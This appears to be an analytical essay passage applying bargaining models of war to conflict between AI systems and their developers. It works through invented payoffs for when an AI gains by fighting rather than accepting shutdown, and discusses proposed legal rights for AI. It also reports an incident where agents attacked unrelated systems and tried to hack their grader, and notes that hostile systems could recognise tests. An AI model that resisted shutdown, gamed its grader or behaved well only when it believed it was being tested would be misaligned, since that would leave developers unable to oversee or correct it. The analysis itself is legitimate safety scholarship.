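The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied the bargaining model of war to a possible conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own. He argues that both of Fearon's main obstacles to a deal would be especially serious in such a conflict. People struggle to measure what an AI system can do or understand how it reasons, so each side could misjudge the other. An AI system's abilities could also grow so fast that it would soon have reason to break a deal it accepted while weak. Goldstein therefore favours better measurement and limits on how quickly AI improves. The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing could serve the same purpose, although the companies have mainly defended them as a way to keep people in control.

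Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have also proposed letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AI systems each do best by attacking. They argue that if the two sides could trade safely, both would lose future gains from trade by fighting.

An example with invented numbers shows when this might work. Suppose an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of winning a fight with its developer. Winning is worth 100 to it, and fighting subtracts 5 whether it wins or loses, so a fight is worth 5 on average. Continuing to work is worth 10, and being shut down is worth 0. The system expects to gain by fighting only if it thinks the developer is more than 50 per cent likely to shut it down if it doesn't fight.

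The developer loses 20 by shutting down a useful system. In a fight, it would lose 1,000 if the system won, or 100 on average. A pre-emptive shutdown therefore makes sense only if the system already has something to gain by fighting, and otherwise wastes 20. A developer that can't tell should shut the system down if it sees more than a one-in-five chance of a fight, assuming the shutdown is sure to work. If it would lose 10,000 in a defeat, the threshold falls to one in fifty. But a developer known for such shutdowns could push the system's estimate of the chance of being shut down above 50 per cent and create the danger it feared, as with Schelling's homeowner and burglar.

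Legal rights could change the system's incentives in either direction.

| Case | Value of fighting | Value of continuing to work | Chance of shutdown above which the system gains by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Rights double the value of working | 5 | 20 | 75% |
| Rights also double the chance of winning a fight | 15 | 20 | 25% |

Property makes peace more valuable to an AI system, but it could also pay for the computers and services the system would need to fight. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore looks safer when applied to systems that could do little harm with what they earned. But people most need a reliable peace with the most capable systems, which are also the most likely to turn wealth into power.

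The argument so far treats an AI system like a state with settled preferences, but a system's dispositions come largely from training, and its developer can change them. If training produced a system that didn't mind being shut down, the system would have no reason to resist shutdown, and nobody would have to earn its trust. Developers can also test the same system thousands of times, which no government can do with a rival.

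Training can also go wrong in ways that no bargain would fix. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. A threat of shutdown would hardly deter agents that accept their own destruction, and a promise of property might not motivate them either.

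People can still ask how far to trust an AI system in Kydd's sense, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of trustworthiness if a hostile system could recognise the test.

It is less clear what a developer loses if an AI system stops trusting it. A system that remembers nothing between conversations can't hold a broken promise against the developer. Later systems might learn of the promise from their training data, but training will also shape how they respond to it. If a system has no lasting goals, breaking a promise to it may not reduce its future cooperation. The developer could lose a lot if the system had lasting goals, knew how the developer had treated earlier systems, and had become so powerful that the developer needed its cooperation.
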